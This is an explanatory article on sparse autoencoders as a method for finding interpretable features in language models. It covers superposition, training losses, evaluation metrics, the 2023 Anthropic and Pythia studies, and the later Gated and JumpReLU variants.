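# Finding interpretable concepts inside language models without labels

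## What a feature is and how a sparse dictionary finds one

A language model turns text into long lists of unlabeled numbers. Unsupervised concept discovery is the part of interpretability research that tries to break these lists into pieces a person can name, such as "mentions a city" or "is in French", without specifying the concepts in advance. Its main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rebuilds the model's internal numbers from a few active units. Researchers hope that each unit will stand for one concept.

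### Inside a language model

Text enters the model as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Almost all current language models are transformers, and the usual description of them in interpretability work comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own results back in:

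new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part works on one token at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the stream's size. The numbers in the middle are the values of the block's neurons. One standard nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, and an MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer for one token, though the word is also used for the value of a single unit.

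After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training lowers the next-token loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a lot of text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of about 3. This loss does not reward the model for storing concepts in a form that people can read.

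### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Some neurons respond to one recognizable concept, but many don't. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. The individual coordinates of the residual stream are even less useful for finding concepts, because they have no special status. If you rotated the whole stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly the same.

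So researchers look for directions instead. On this view a concept corresponds to some direction in the space of activations, and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of the directions for whatever concepts are present:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation, each d is a direction, and each f measures how strongly the concept for that direction is present. A feature, in this sense, is a direction that the model supposedly uses for one concept. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that we might expect this format because networks consist mostly of linear operations, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step. They also consider three definitions of "feature" without committing firmly to any. The format may not fit everything. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*,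 discuss evidence that models place days and months on circles in a plane, though researchers still disagree about how to interpret those circles.

If concepts are directions, a model with n dimensions can hold only n of them at right angles to one another. But the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. The superposition hypothesis is that models use such directions to store more features than they have dimensions, with a bit of interference between them. Neurons would then be polysemantic because there are fewer neurons than features.

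Elhage, Hume and their coauthors showed the effect in a toy network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks."

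A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features each align with their own neuron, rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions stay perpendicular and don't interfere. Bricken and colleagues describe another case, in which four equally likely situations never occur together, each calls for a different next token, and the model has one neuron that can only be on or off. The lowest achievable loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron fires in one situation and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it fires in two, so next-token training favors the polysemantic neuron. Superposition remains the usual motivation for sparse autoencoders, although some researchers argued in 2026 that single neurons are easier to interpret than superposition implies.

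### Three concepts in a plane

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest useful example, which has three concepts and two dimensions. Each concept is represented by an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two. We read off a concept by taking the dot product of the activation with that concept's arrow (multiplying matching coordinates and adding), then applying ReLU. An arrow's dot product with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −½.

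If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the three dot products are 1, −½ and −½. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. Two dimensions can therefore represent three concepts without error when only one is present.

When the first two concepts are present together, the activation is the sum of their arrows. The readings are 1 − ½ = 0.5 for the first concept, 0.5 for the second, and 0 for the third, so the method finds the right concepts but at half their true strength. If the strengths are unequal, it can miss a concept entirely. At strengths 1 and 0.4, the weaker concept gets 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which ReLU sets to 0. When all three are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, so no method could distinguish this case from one with no concepts present.

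The trick depends on sparsity, meaning that most concepts are absent from most text and so rarely occur together. If three concepts are each present on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, only about 1% of the tokens with any of these concepts have more than one. If each is present on half the tokens, the figure is 57%.

Real models have many more dimensions, so their concept vectors can overlap less. The largest overlap between any two of d unit vectors in m dimensions is at least the square root of (d − m) / (m(d − 1)), a limit known as the Welch bound. For three vectors in a plane, the bound is ½, so the 120-degree arrangement is the best possible. For 131,072 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, it is only about 0.015. But many concepts can be present on one token, and small overlaps add up. Fifty other concepts at full strength, each overlapping by 0.015 with random sign, would typically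 disturb a reading by about 0.1. A threshold can filter out a disturbance of that size, as long as the number of active concepts stays small.

### Looking for a chosen concept, or for whatever is there

All of this assumed that somebody already knew the arrows. In a trained model nobody does.

With labels, finding a feature is fairly easy. To look for "is in French", a researcher collects passages in French and in other languages, runs the model on them, records the activations, and fits a direction whose dot product with the activations separates the two groups. This method, called a linear probe, tests for a concept its builder chose. A good score shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that many properties can be read this way even from networks with random, untrained weights.

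An unsupervised method takes activations without labels and proposes thousands of directions at once, which people or other language models then try to name. It can find concepts that nobody would have thought to label. For example, one unit in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely responds to strings in base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits, but specifically to those that decode to ordinary text. A probe's builder can check its predictions against labels, but an unsupervised method's results can't be checked this way because nobody has a list of the features a language model contains.

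### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder consists of two short equations. The encoder turns an activation x into a longer vector f, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation of x:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each entry of f is the value of one latent, a unit of the dictionary. Each row of the matrix W_enc is the pattern that one latent detects, and the bias b_enc shifts the point at which the latent turns on, so a negative bias acts as a threshold against interference. The function σ is ReLU in the basic version and, after successful training, keeps most latents at exactly zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction when active. These columns are the learned dictionary, the candidates for the model's features. The decoder also adds a constant offset, b_dec, to every reconstruction.

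In the three-arrow example, suppose the arrows are both the rows of W_enc and the columns of W_dec, and both biases are zero. The reconstruction is then perfect when one concept is present, but half the right length when two are present at equal strength.

To train the autoencoder, researchers run the language model over a large body of text, save its activations at one chosen layer, and adjust the two matrices and biases to minimize

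loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sparsity term)

The language model's own weights stay fixed. The first part of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The sparsity term is a penalty for using latents, in the basic version the sum of their values, and λ sets its weight. Each column of W_dec is also usually held at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents' values and lengthening the columns to compensate.

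Both parts of the loss are necessary. Without the sparsity term, a wide autoencoder can copy its input by using one latent for the positive part of each coordinate and another for the negative part. The reconstruction is then exact but explains nothing. Extreme sparsity is no more informative. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a standard set of tests for these dictionaries, notes that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per token could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own latent. The loss does not measure interpretability. Researchers hope that, between these extremes, an autoencoder will reach the lowest loss by using the model's own features.

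The dictionary has more latents than the activation has dimensions because of superposition. If a layer holds more features than dimensions, a method such as principal component analysis, which returns at most one direction per dimension, can't give each feature its own direction. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, 8 and 32 times the width of the activation. Researchers chose these sizes without measuring how many features the model has, so the number of latents may not match the number of features. This is one reason to keep the terms "latent" and "feature" separate.

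The encoder is deliberately simple, with one matrix followed by ReLU. When two of the three arrows are active at once, a single dot product gets their strengths wrong, and a more complex procedure could recover the true strengths by searching over possible combinations. But Bricken and colleagues worried that such a procedure might find structure that the language model itself can't access. The simple encoder is close to what the model's own MLP layers can do. Their argument is reasonable, though Shi and colleagues say it has yet to be tested empirically.

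### Scoring a dictionary

The simplest score is L0, the average number of latents active on a token. Karvonen and colleagues give 20 to 200 as the typical range, out of a dictionary of thousands or more. A dictionary with a lower L0 is easier to read but, other things being equal, reconstructs less of the original activation.

Explained variance measures how closely the reconstruction matches the original activations. It is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation. Its weakness is that it treats all variation alike, although a direction along which activations vary a lot may affect the model's predictions much less than one along which they vary little.

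Loss recovered gets around this by putting the reconstruction back into the model. Run the model on some text three times: once normally, once with the activations at the chosen layer replaced by their reconstructions, and once with those activations set to zero. Call the three next-token losses H_orig, H_SAE and H_zero. Then

loss recovered = (H_SAE − H_zero) / (H_orig − H_zero)

A score of 1 means the swap did no harm, and 0 means it did as much harm as zeroing the layer's activations. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely scored 79%, so the swap did 21% as much harm as zeroing the MLP's activations.

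The score depends on how much deletion raises the loss. Suppose the normal loss is 3 and the swap raises it to 3.5. If deletion gives a loss of 8, the score is 90%. If deletion gives 12, the same swap scores 94%. Zeroing the residual stream removes everything earlier layers computed for the token, so a high score there can accompany an increase in loss that would look serious in any other setting.

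None of these numbers says whether a latent means anything to a person. For that, researchers mostly rely on automated interpretability, which began with OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* in 2023, where GPT-4 wrote and scored explanations for every neuron in GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the idea to large dictionaries. The procedure for one latent goes roughly like this:

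1. Run the language model and the autoencoder over a large body of text, and record where the latent activates and how strongly.
2. Show a second language model a sample of those passages with the activating tokens marked (Paulo and his coauthors used 40 passages of 32 tokens each), and ask it for a short description of what they share.
3. Give the description to a judge, again a language model, together with new passages in random order. The latent activates on some of them and not on others.
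4. Have the judge predict which are which, and score the description by how well the predictions match the recorded activations.

In "simulation" scoring, the judge predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between those predictions and the real values. In "detection" scoring, the judge only says whether each passage activates the latent. Detection takes less compute but is more forgiving, since a description can pass without identifying the right token. SAEBench's version uses fourteen passages per latent, ten of them drawn at random, and reports accuracy. If none of the ten random passages happens to activate the latent, a judge that always answered "no" would score 71%, so a score in the seventies is less impressive than it sounds.

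These scores can also be unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the type of autoencoder did on both language models they tested. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, a small open model, the draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. Average scores stayed fairly steady, but the ranking of individual latents did not. Under most scoring methods, the ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. A dictionary's average score is therefore probably somewhat informative, but a single latent's score from one run is weak evidence about that latent.

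These scores only partly answer three questions about the method. The first is how faithful the reconstruction is, and whether the model needs whatever is missing from it. Explained variance and loss recovered address this directly, but with the weaknesses already described. The second is whether training converges, so that a second run with a different seed (the random number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data) produces the same dictionary. Each score here applies to a single dictionary, so two dictionaries that share almost no directions could have identical scores. The third is whether the latents are concepts. An automated interpretability score tests whether a description predicts when a latent activates, and a description can pass that test even if the latent combines part of one concept with part of another, or tracks something in the text that the language model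 never uses.

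## From sparse coding of images to the first language-model dictionaries, 1996 to 2023

The sparse autoencoder's loss function comes from vision research. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) wanted to explain why cells at the first stage of the mammalian visual cortex respond to small edges and stripes at particular angles. They proposed that these cells form a sparse code, which represents each image with only a few patterns from a large set.

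They modeled a patch of an image, I, as a sum of patterns φᵢ with weights aᵢ, and looked for the patterns that minimize

‖I − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

Here σ is a fixed scale and S is a penalty that grows as a weight moves away from zero. They tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²), and got similar results with all three. With |x|, this is the loss of the basic sparse autoencoder, applied to images instead of activations. The penalty favors codes concentrated in a few weights. Two weights of about 0.71 have the same sum of squares as a 1 and a 0, but under |x| the first pair has a penalty of about 1.41 and the second has a penalty of 1.

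Olshausen and Field trained 192 initially random patterns on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten nature photographs of the American Northwest. After about 400,000 patches the patterns had settled, and most were small edges or stripes, each with its own position, angle and scale. By contrast, principal component analysis on such patches gives patterns that spread over the whole patch. The learned patterns matched biology well but not exactly. They were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for real cells.

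They also ran the algorithm on artificial images made from known patterns, and it recovered those patterns even when they overlapped. Photographs, like a language model's activations, have no known set of patterns to check the results against. A follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), covered the case where there are more patterns than dimensions, which matters most for superposition.

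### Searching for codes, and skipping the search

The patterns and the weights are both unknown, and the best choice of one depends on the other, so Olshausen and Field alternated between the two. They kept the patterns fixed while an iterative solver found the weights for each patch, and adjusted the patterns slightly after every 100 patches.

A widely used version of this alternation comes from Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*. It repeats two steps:

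1. Keep the directions fixed, and search for a sparse set of weights that rebuilds each example well.
2. Go through the directions one at a time. Take the examples that use a direction, subtract what all the other directions contribute, and replace the direction with the one that best fits the remainder. Adjust its weights at the same time.

Step 2 finds the best fit with a singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation that gives the method its name. The k-means clustering algorithm is the special case in which every example uses exactly one direction with a weight of 1.

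Step 1 can use any of several search methods. One of them, matching pursuit, picks the direction with the largest dot product, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats on what is left. In the earlier example of three arrows in a plane, the first two concepts were present at strengths 1 and 0.4, and one round of dot products and ReLU missed the second. Matching pursuit, allowing only positive weights, first gives the first arrow a weight of 0.8. After it subtracts that arrow's contribution, the second arrow's dot product with the remainder is 0.3, so the method detects the second concept. A third step raises the first estimate to 0.95, and further steps approach the true strengths.

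This search has to be run separately for every example and repeated whenever the directions change. Finding the sparsest code is also NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that works in general. A sparse autoencoder avoids the search by training an encoder to estimate the code in one pass. Each training step improves both the encoder and the directions. Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classical methods before choosing the autoencoder, partly because it can handle billions of activations. However, the encoder can make the same kind of mistake as the single round of dot products above.

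### Word senses and transformer factors

Before transformers, language software commonly gave each word a single fixed vector, called a word embedding, even if the word had several meanings. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora and colleagues, 2016) used sparse coding to separate these vectors into the words' different senses. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea by writing "apple" as 0.22 of a "mobile & IT" direction, 0.16 of "fruit", 0.11 of "organism", 0.09 of "dessert" and 0.42 of other things.

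Yun and his coauthors, including Olshausen, then applied sparse coding to a transformer because they wanted an alternative to probes. They learned one dictionary for the outputs of all the layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google, and found the codes by iterative search.

One direction in their dictionary, number 30, responded to "left" in the sense of "departed". At the input, its average value was the same whether "left" was a verb or something else. By layer 2 the value was higher for the verb, and by layer 4 the two groups hardly overlapped. A classifier using only this value at layer 4 identified the verbs with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96.5%. A version of BERT trained with labels to tag parts of speech scored 96.3%. This is a striking result for a direction learned without labels, but the comparison favors it a little because the researchers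 chose this direction for this word, while a tagger has to handle every word.

Other directions responded to longer patterns, such as several adjectives in a row or a measurement followed by its conversion, as in "56 inches (140 cm)". But most of this evidence came from the inputs on which a direction was strongest. Bricken and colleagues later warned that a polysemantic neuron can seem to have a single meaning if you read only its top examples.

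### When a network starts to share dimensions

None of this explained why a network would store more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues studied that question with the toy networks behind the pentagon described earlier. The input x is a list of n made-up features. Each is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

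h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. Sparsity affects what the network learns only if the network has the ReLU. Without the ReLU, it keeps the m most important features and drops the rest.

The smallest case has two equally important features and a single number to store them in. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is present. The network could store one feature perfectly and always output the average for the other. Its expected squared error is the variance of the dropped feature, p/3 − p²/4. Or it could store the first feature as a positive number and the second as a negative one. ReLU recovers either feature correctly when it occurs alone, so errors arise only when both are present, and the expected squared error is p²/3. Sharing the number gives a lower error when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. If each feature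 is present 10% of the time, sharing reduces the error about ninefold.

Elhage and colleagues compared such options mathematically and by training networks, varying sparsity and the second feature's importance. The best arrangement changed abruptly at certain values, which they likened to a phase change in physics. They also trained larger networks, including one that represented 20 features of decreasing importance in five dimensions. As the features became sparser, the less important ones began to share dimensions first, and at high sparsity even the most important ones did.

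### Recovering known features with an autoencoder

Researchers knew the features in the toy networks because they had made them up. In the interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), at the AI safety company Conjecture, tested whether someone could recover the features from the compressed activations alone. They generated artificial activations from twice as many features as dimensions, each a random direction. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They then trained a plain sparse autoencoder on the activations.

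They scored the autoencoder by finding the most similar direction in the learned dictionary for each true direction, then averaging these similarities. They were a little surprised that it recovered nearly all the true directions over an almost tenfold range of penalty weights, and with dictionaries up to eight times as large as necessary. But when the penalty was too low, the autoencoder could rebuild the activations well from the wrong directions, so a low reconstruction error didn't prove that it had found the true ones.

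For data whose true features are unknown, they suggested comparing dictionaries of different sizes, because correct dictionaries should agree, while wrong ones can differ in many ways. They tried this on the MLP activations of a small six-layer language model. The dictionaries often disagreed, and the results differed too much from those on artificial data to interpret with confidence. They very tentatively estimated that the model, whose residual stream had 256 dimensions, held more than 100,000 features. If that was right, they wrote, extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training those models.

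Sharkey later regretted publishing the number, because readers made too much of it. He also suspected that the autoencoders on the language model hadn't been trained for long enough.

### The two studies of 2023

Two teams applied the method to language models in 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), a project that Sharkey supervised, used two small open models from the Pythia family. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained their own one-layer transformer. In such a model, a latent in the MLP dictionary has an almost linear effect on the next-token prediction, which makes the effect easy to calculate. Both teams used text from the Pile, a large public collection.

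| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | One-layer transformer |
| Activations | Mainly the residual stream (512 or 1,024 dimensions) | MLP neurons (512) |
| Latents | Half to 8 times the number of dimensions | 512 to 131,072 (1 to 256 times) |
| Training data | 5 to 50 million activations | About 8 billion activations |
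| Encoder and decoder | One shared matrix | Separate matrices |

Cunningham's team used far less training data than Bricken's and could train a dictionary in under an hour on one graphics processor. Bricken's team found that more data made the latents look sharper and easier to interpret, so they collected billions of activations and used each only once. In the dictionary they analyzed in most detail, 168 of the 4,096 latents were dead, and another 292 activated on less than one token in a million. They left both groups out of their ratings.

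### How readable the latents were

Of their tests, Bricken and colleagues trusted ratings by a human reader most. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. For each one, he looked at examples from the whole range of activation strengths and formed a hypothesis. He then gave up to 14 points in total for his confidence in the hypothesis, how well it fitted the text and the predicted tokens, and how specific it was. The median latent scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis.

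This is a big gap, but it comes from one rater, who was a coauthor, and from 162 latents and neurons in a very small model. In 2026, some researchers disputed the poor verdict on neurons. Automated tests with Anthropic's model Claude also favored latents, as Jermyn's ratings had, but showed a smaller gap. Claude used a description of each latent or neuron to predict which tokens that latent or neuron would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

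Cunningham and colleagues relied on automated simulation scores. GPT-4 described each latent from five strongly activating passages, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the latent's activations on ten others, five strongly activating and five random. The researchers compared 150 latents per layer with the same number of directions from other methods, including principal component analysis and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data least resemble a bell curve.

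In the early layers of Pythia-70M, the latents scored much higher than everything else. By layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. The coordinates of the residual stream did no better than random directions.

The scores of individual latents also varied widely around these averages. The first five latents in one dictionary, in arbitrary order, had descriptions such as "legal terms and court case references" and scores of 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. A dictionary could be more interpretable than the alternatives even if GPT-4 had not found good descriptions for most of its latents.

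### One latent, followed from input to output

The best evidence in either study concerns a handful of individual latents. Bricken and colleagues chose theirs because a program could check them. For example, latent 3450 appeared to respond to Arabic script, which a program can recognize without human judgment.

Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active. That share rose from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% at high values. The latent was not active on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", where another latent for Arabic was active instead. Across 40 million tokens, the latent's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the program's estimate of whether the text was Arabic.

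The autoencoder was trained without information about how these activations affected the model's output, so those effects provided a separate test. When active, the latent raised the scores of tokens that encode Arabic characters. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted its contribution from the activations on Arabic text, the model became worse at predicting the Arabic tokens that followed. This is better evidence than a good description of the latent because it shows that the model uses the direction.

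The latent did not correspond to any single neuron. Arabic appeared in the 20 strongest examples of only one neuron, and in just one of those examples. The neuron whose activity was most similar to the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

Finally, the team trained a second transformer from a different random seed, then trained a dictionary on its activations. One latent in this dictionary had a correlation of 0.91 with the original latent. For a typical latent in the first dictionary, the best match in the second had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Many latents therefore had a recognizable counterpart, but often not an exact one.

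Cunningham and colleagues studied latent 556, which responded mostly to apostrophes. When they removed it from the residual stream, the score fell most for the token "s", as in "let's" or a possessive. Other latents corresponded to the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't", so the label "apostrophe" would have been too broad for latent 556.

They also tested latents in groups. They gave Pythia-410M text such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" and tried to make it answer as if the second name had been Vanessa. They ran the model on the version with Vanessa and copied the values of selected latents into the original run. Changing the answer by a given amount took fewer latents than principal components, but a dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage. Sparser dictionaries couldn't bring the answer as close to the target, because their reconstructions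 left more out.

### How much of the model the dictionaries kept

Bricken's dictionary of 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the loss, and one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. But Bricken and colleagues thought these percentages probably overstated how well the dictionaries worked, because the baseline was a model with its MLP deleted, which performs especially poorly. In informal experiments, they got similarly high percentages by training a new transformer with a small MLP. They also expected a long tail of rare features, so recovering the last few percent could require far more latents than the first 79%.

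Cunningham and colleagues found that replacing the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their dictionary's reconstruction raised perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the next-token loss, so the loss increased by about 0.47. I think that is a serious drop in ability for a change at one layer. They suggested training future dictionaries to preserve the model's output instead of its activations.

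Their method did worse on MLP activations. In some dictionaries with twice as many latents as the layer had neurons, fewer than half of the latents were active enough to interpret, leaving fewer usable latents than neurons. Bricken's team had reduced this problem by restarting dead latents during training, the first of several remedies.

### The model or the text?

Bricken and colleagues tested whether a dictionary finds neat categories only because the text contains them. They shuffled the numbers within each of their transformer's weight matrices, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained a new dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the new dictionary's latents responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and the team could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training had given the original model a richer structure than the text alone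 would produce.

The automated scores gave the opposite result. The median was higher for the shuffled model, because a latent that responds to one token is very easy to describe. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found similar scores for random and trained transformers. The 2023 conclusion therefore depended on human judgment and on tests of how latents affect the output. The team ran the most thorough of those tests on a few latents chosen because they were easy to check.

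### What people took from it

The two studies made sparse autoencoders the leading method for this problem. Bricken and colleagues wrote that the results made them more confident in some version of the superposition hypothesis, and that much of the remaining work might be engineering and scaling. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the experiment on another one-layer model and found that he could interpret a significant fraction of the latents. But more than half of all his latents hardly ever activated, and their encoder directions were nearly all the same. He couldn't work out what that direction meant.

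Cunningham and colleagues mentioned a larger hope, called enumerative safety, that a complete list of a model's features might let researchers guarantee that the model will not do something dangerous, such as deceive people. Neither study came close to a complete list, and producing one looked daunting. Bricken and colleagues estimated that a dictionary with 100 latents per neuron, for one MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters.

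Bricken's team also had no reliable measure of a dictionary's quality. They had hoped that the best dictionary would give the shortest total description of the data, but description length did not track how interpretable the latents seemed. A latent's weak activations fitted its interpretation less well than its strong ones, which could mean that the directions were slightly off. Larger dictionaries also divided concepts more finely, and one had over a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts. The team suspected that the model does make some of these distinctions, but acknowledged that the sparsity penalty might be producing others.

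The two teams tended toward different views on whether a single correct dictionary exists. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would arrive at some ideal set of features, and that smaller ones give a coarser summary of that set. Cunningham and colleagues had looked for a penalty at which the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy changes sharply, as it might if the activations had one natural decomposition. The trade-off changed smoothly, which they took as some evidence against a single correct answer, though they said they would need many more experiments to be sure.

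## Enforcing sparsity and keeping the whole dictionary in use, 2024 to 2026

The 2023 teams kept their dictionaries sparse by penalizing the sum of the latents' values (the L1 penalty). This caused two problems as researchers moved to bigger models and dictionaries. The penalty made the latents' values too low, and in the largest dictionaries more than half of the latents could stop activating. Most changes to training in 2024 addressed one of these problems.

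### How the L1 penalty shrinks values

Researchers want to limit L0, the number of active latents. But gradient descent adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and L0 provides no such direction because it stays flat and then jumps. Researchers use the L1 penalty as a substitute because it changes smoothly, but it also penalizes active latents for having high values.

Take an activation that contains a single concept at strength x, and a latent whose direction has length 1 and matches that concept exactly. If the latent's value is f, then

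loss = (x − f)² + λf

The slope of this loss with respect to f is −2(x − f) + λ, which is zero when

f = x − λ/2

With λ = 0.2, a true value of 1 comes out as 0.9, because the correct answer, f = 1, has a loss of 0.2, while f = 0.9 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19. The latent is active in both cases, so the error doesn't increase sparsity. Every value above 0.1 shrinks by 0.1, so 0.3 becomes 0.2, and anything below 0.1 becomes zero. Weak concepts therefore lose the largest share of their strength.

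This effect is called shrinkage. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured it by calculating how much a dictionary's reconstructions had to be scaled up to best fit the original activations. Shrinkage got worse as λ increased.

The DeepMind team tried correcting the shrinkage after training by freezing an autoencoder and learning a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but improved reconstruction much less than their own method did. The penalty had therefore probably made the learned directions worse, as well as lowering the latents' values.

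ReLU also causes a problem because one number, the bias, sets both the point at which a latent turns on and the value it then takes. Suppose a latent's encoder gives about 1 when its concept is present, and interference from other concepts gives up to 0.3 when it is absent. Without a bias, ReLU passes the interference, so the latent is often active when its concept is absent. A bias of −0.3 removes the interference but also reduces the 1 to 0.7.

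### Gated autoencoders

The Gated SAE splits these two jobs. One part of the encoder decides whether each latent is active, and another part estimates its value:

π = W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate

f = (1 if π > 0, otherwise 0) × ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

Each row of W_mag is the matching row of W_gate multiplied by a positive number, so the design needs only two extra numbers per latent.

The on/off gate has the same problem as L0, since it gives no gradient. Rajamanoharan and his coauthors got around this with a loss that has three parts:

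1. The squared error of the reconstruction.
2. An L1 penalty on the positive part of π, which leaves the values from W_mag alone.
3. The squared error of a second reconstruction, which uses the positive part of π as the latents' values and a frozen copy of the decoder.

The third part trains the gate to open for latents that help. Freezing the decoder copy keeps the shrunken values of π from affecting the dictionary's directions, and unfreezing it made results worse.

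"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" tested Gated SAEs on Pythia-2.8B, Google's Gemma-7B and a one-layer model. At many of the sites tested, a Gated SAE needed about half as many active latents as a standard one for the same loss recovered. Each training step of a Gated SAE takes 50% more computation because the decoder runs twice, so for a fair comparison the standard SAEs had 50% more latents. Human raters who didn't know which type they were looking at found the latents about equally interpretable.

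### A threshold for each latent

Because its directions are shared, the gated encoder is mathematically equivalent to an ordinary encoder with the activation function JumpReLU. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold θ and otherwise sets it to zero. In the example above, a threshold of 0.3 removes the interference and leaves the 1 unchanged.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained such an encoder directly, with a separate threshold for each latent and a penalty on L0 itself:

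loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

For a single concept at strength x, using the latent adds λ to the loss and leaving it out adds x², so the best threshold is the square root of λ. With λ = 0.04, concepts stronger than 0.2 keep their full value and weaker ones are set to zero.

The missing gradient now affects the thresholds. If you move a threshold slightly, the loss on a given token usually stays exactly the same, because no latent switches on or off. But the *average* loss over many tokens does change smoothly, since on a few tokens the latent sits right at its threshold. The method estimates the slope from those tokens:

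1. For each latent, find the tokens in the batch on which the encoder's output, before thresholding, lies within a narrow window around θ.
2. For each of them, estimate how much the squared error would rise if the latent switched off, and subtract λ, the saving in the penalty.
3. If the average is positive, lower the threshold. If it is negative, raise it.

In symbols, the estimated slope is

(1 / Nε) Σ [2θ d · (x − x̂) − λ]

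where N is the number of tokens in the batch, ε is the width of the window, d is the latent's direction, and the sum covers only the tokens inside the window. A very narrow window contains few tokens, so the estimate is noisy. A wide one includes tokens that are too far from the threshold to be relevant. They settled on 0.001, after rescaling the activations to a standard size.

On Gemma 2 9B, these dictionaries reconstructed activations more accurately than Gated SAEs at the same L0. They also take less compute to train, because each step needs only one pass through the decoder. But λ sets L0 only indirectly, so reaching a particular L0 can take several training runs. The paper also describes a version that trains toward a chosen L0 by penalizing (L0/target − 1)² instead.

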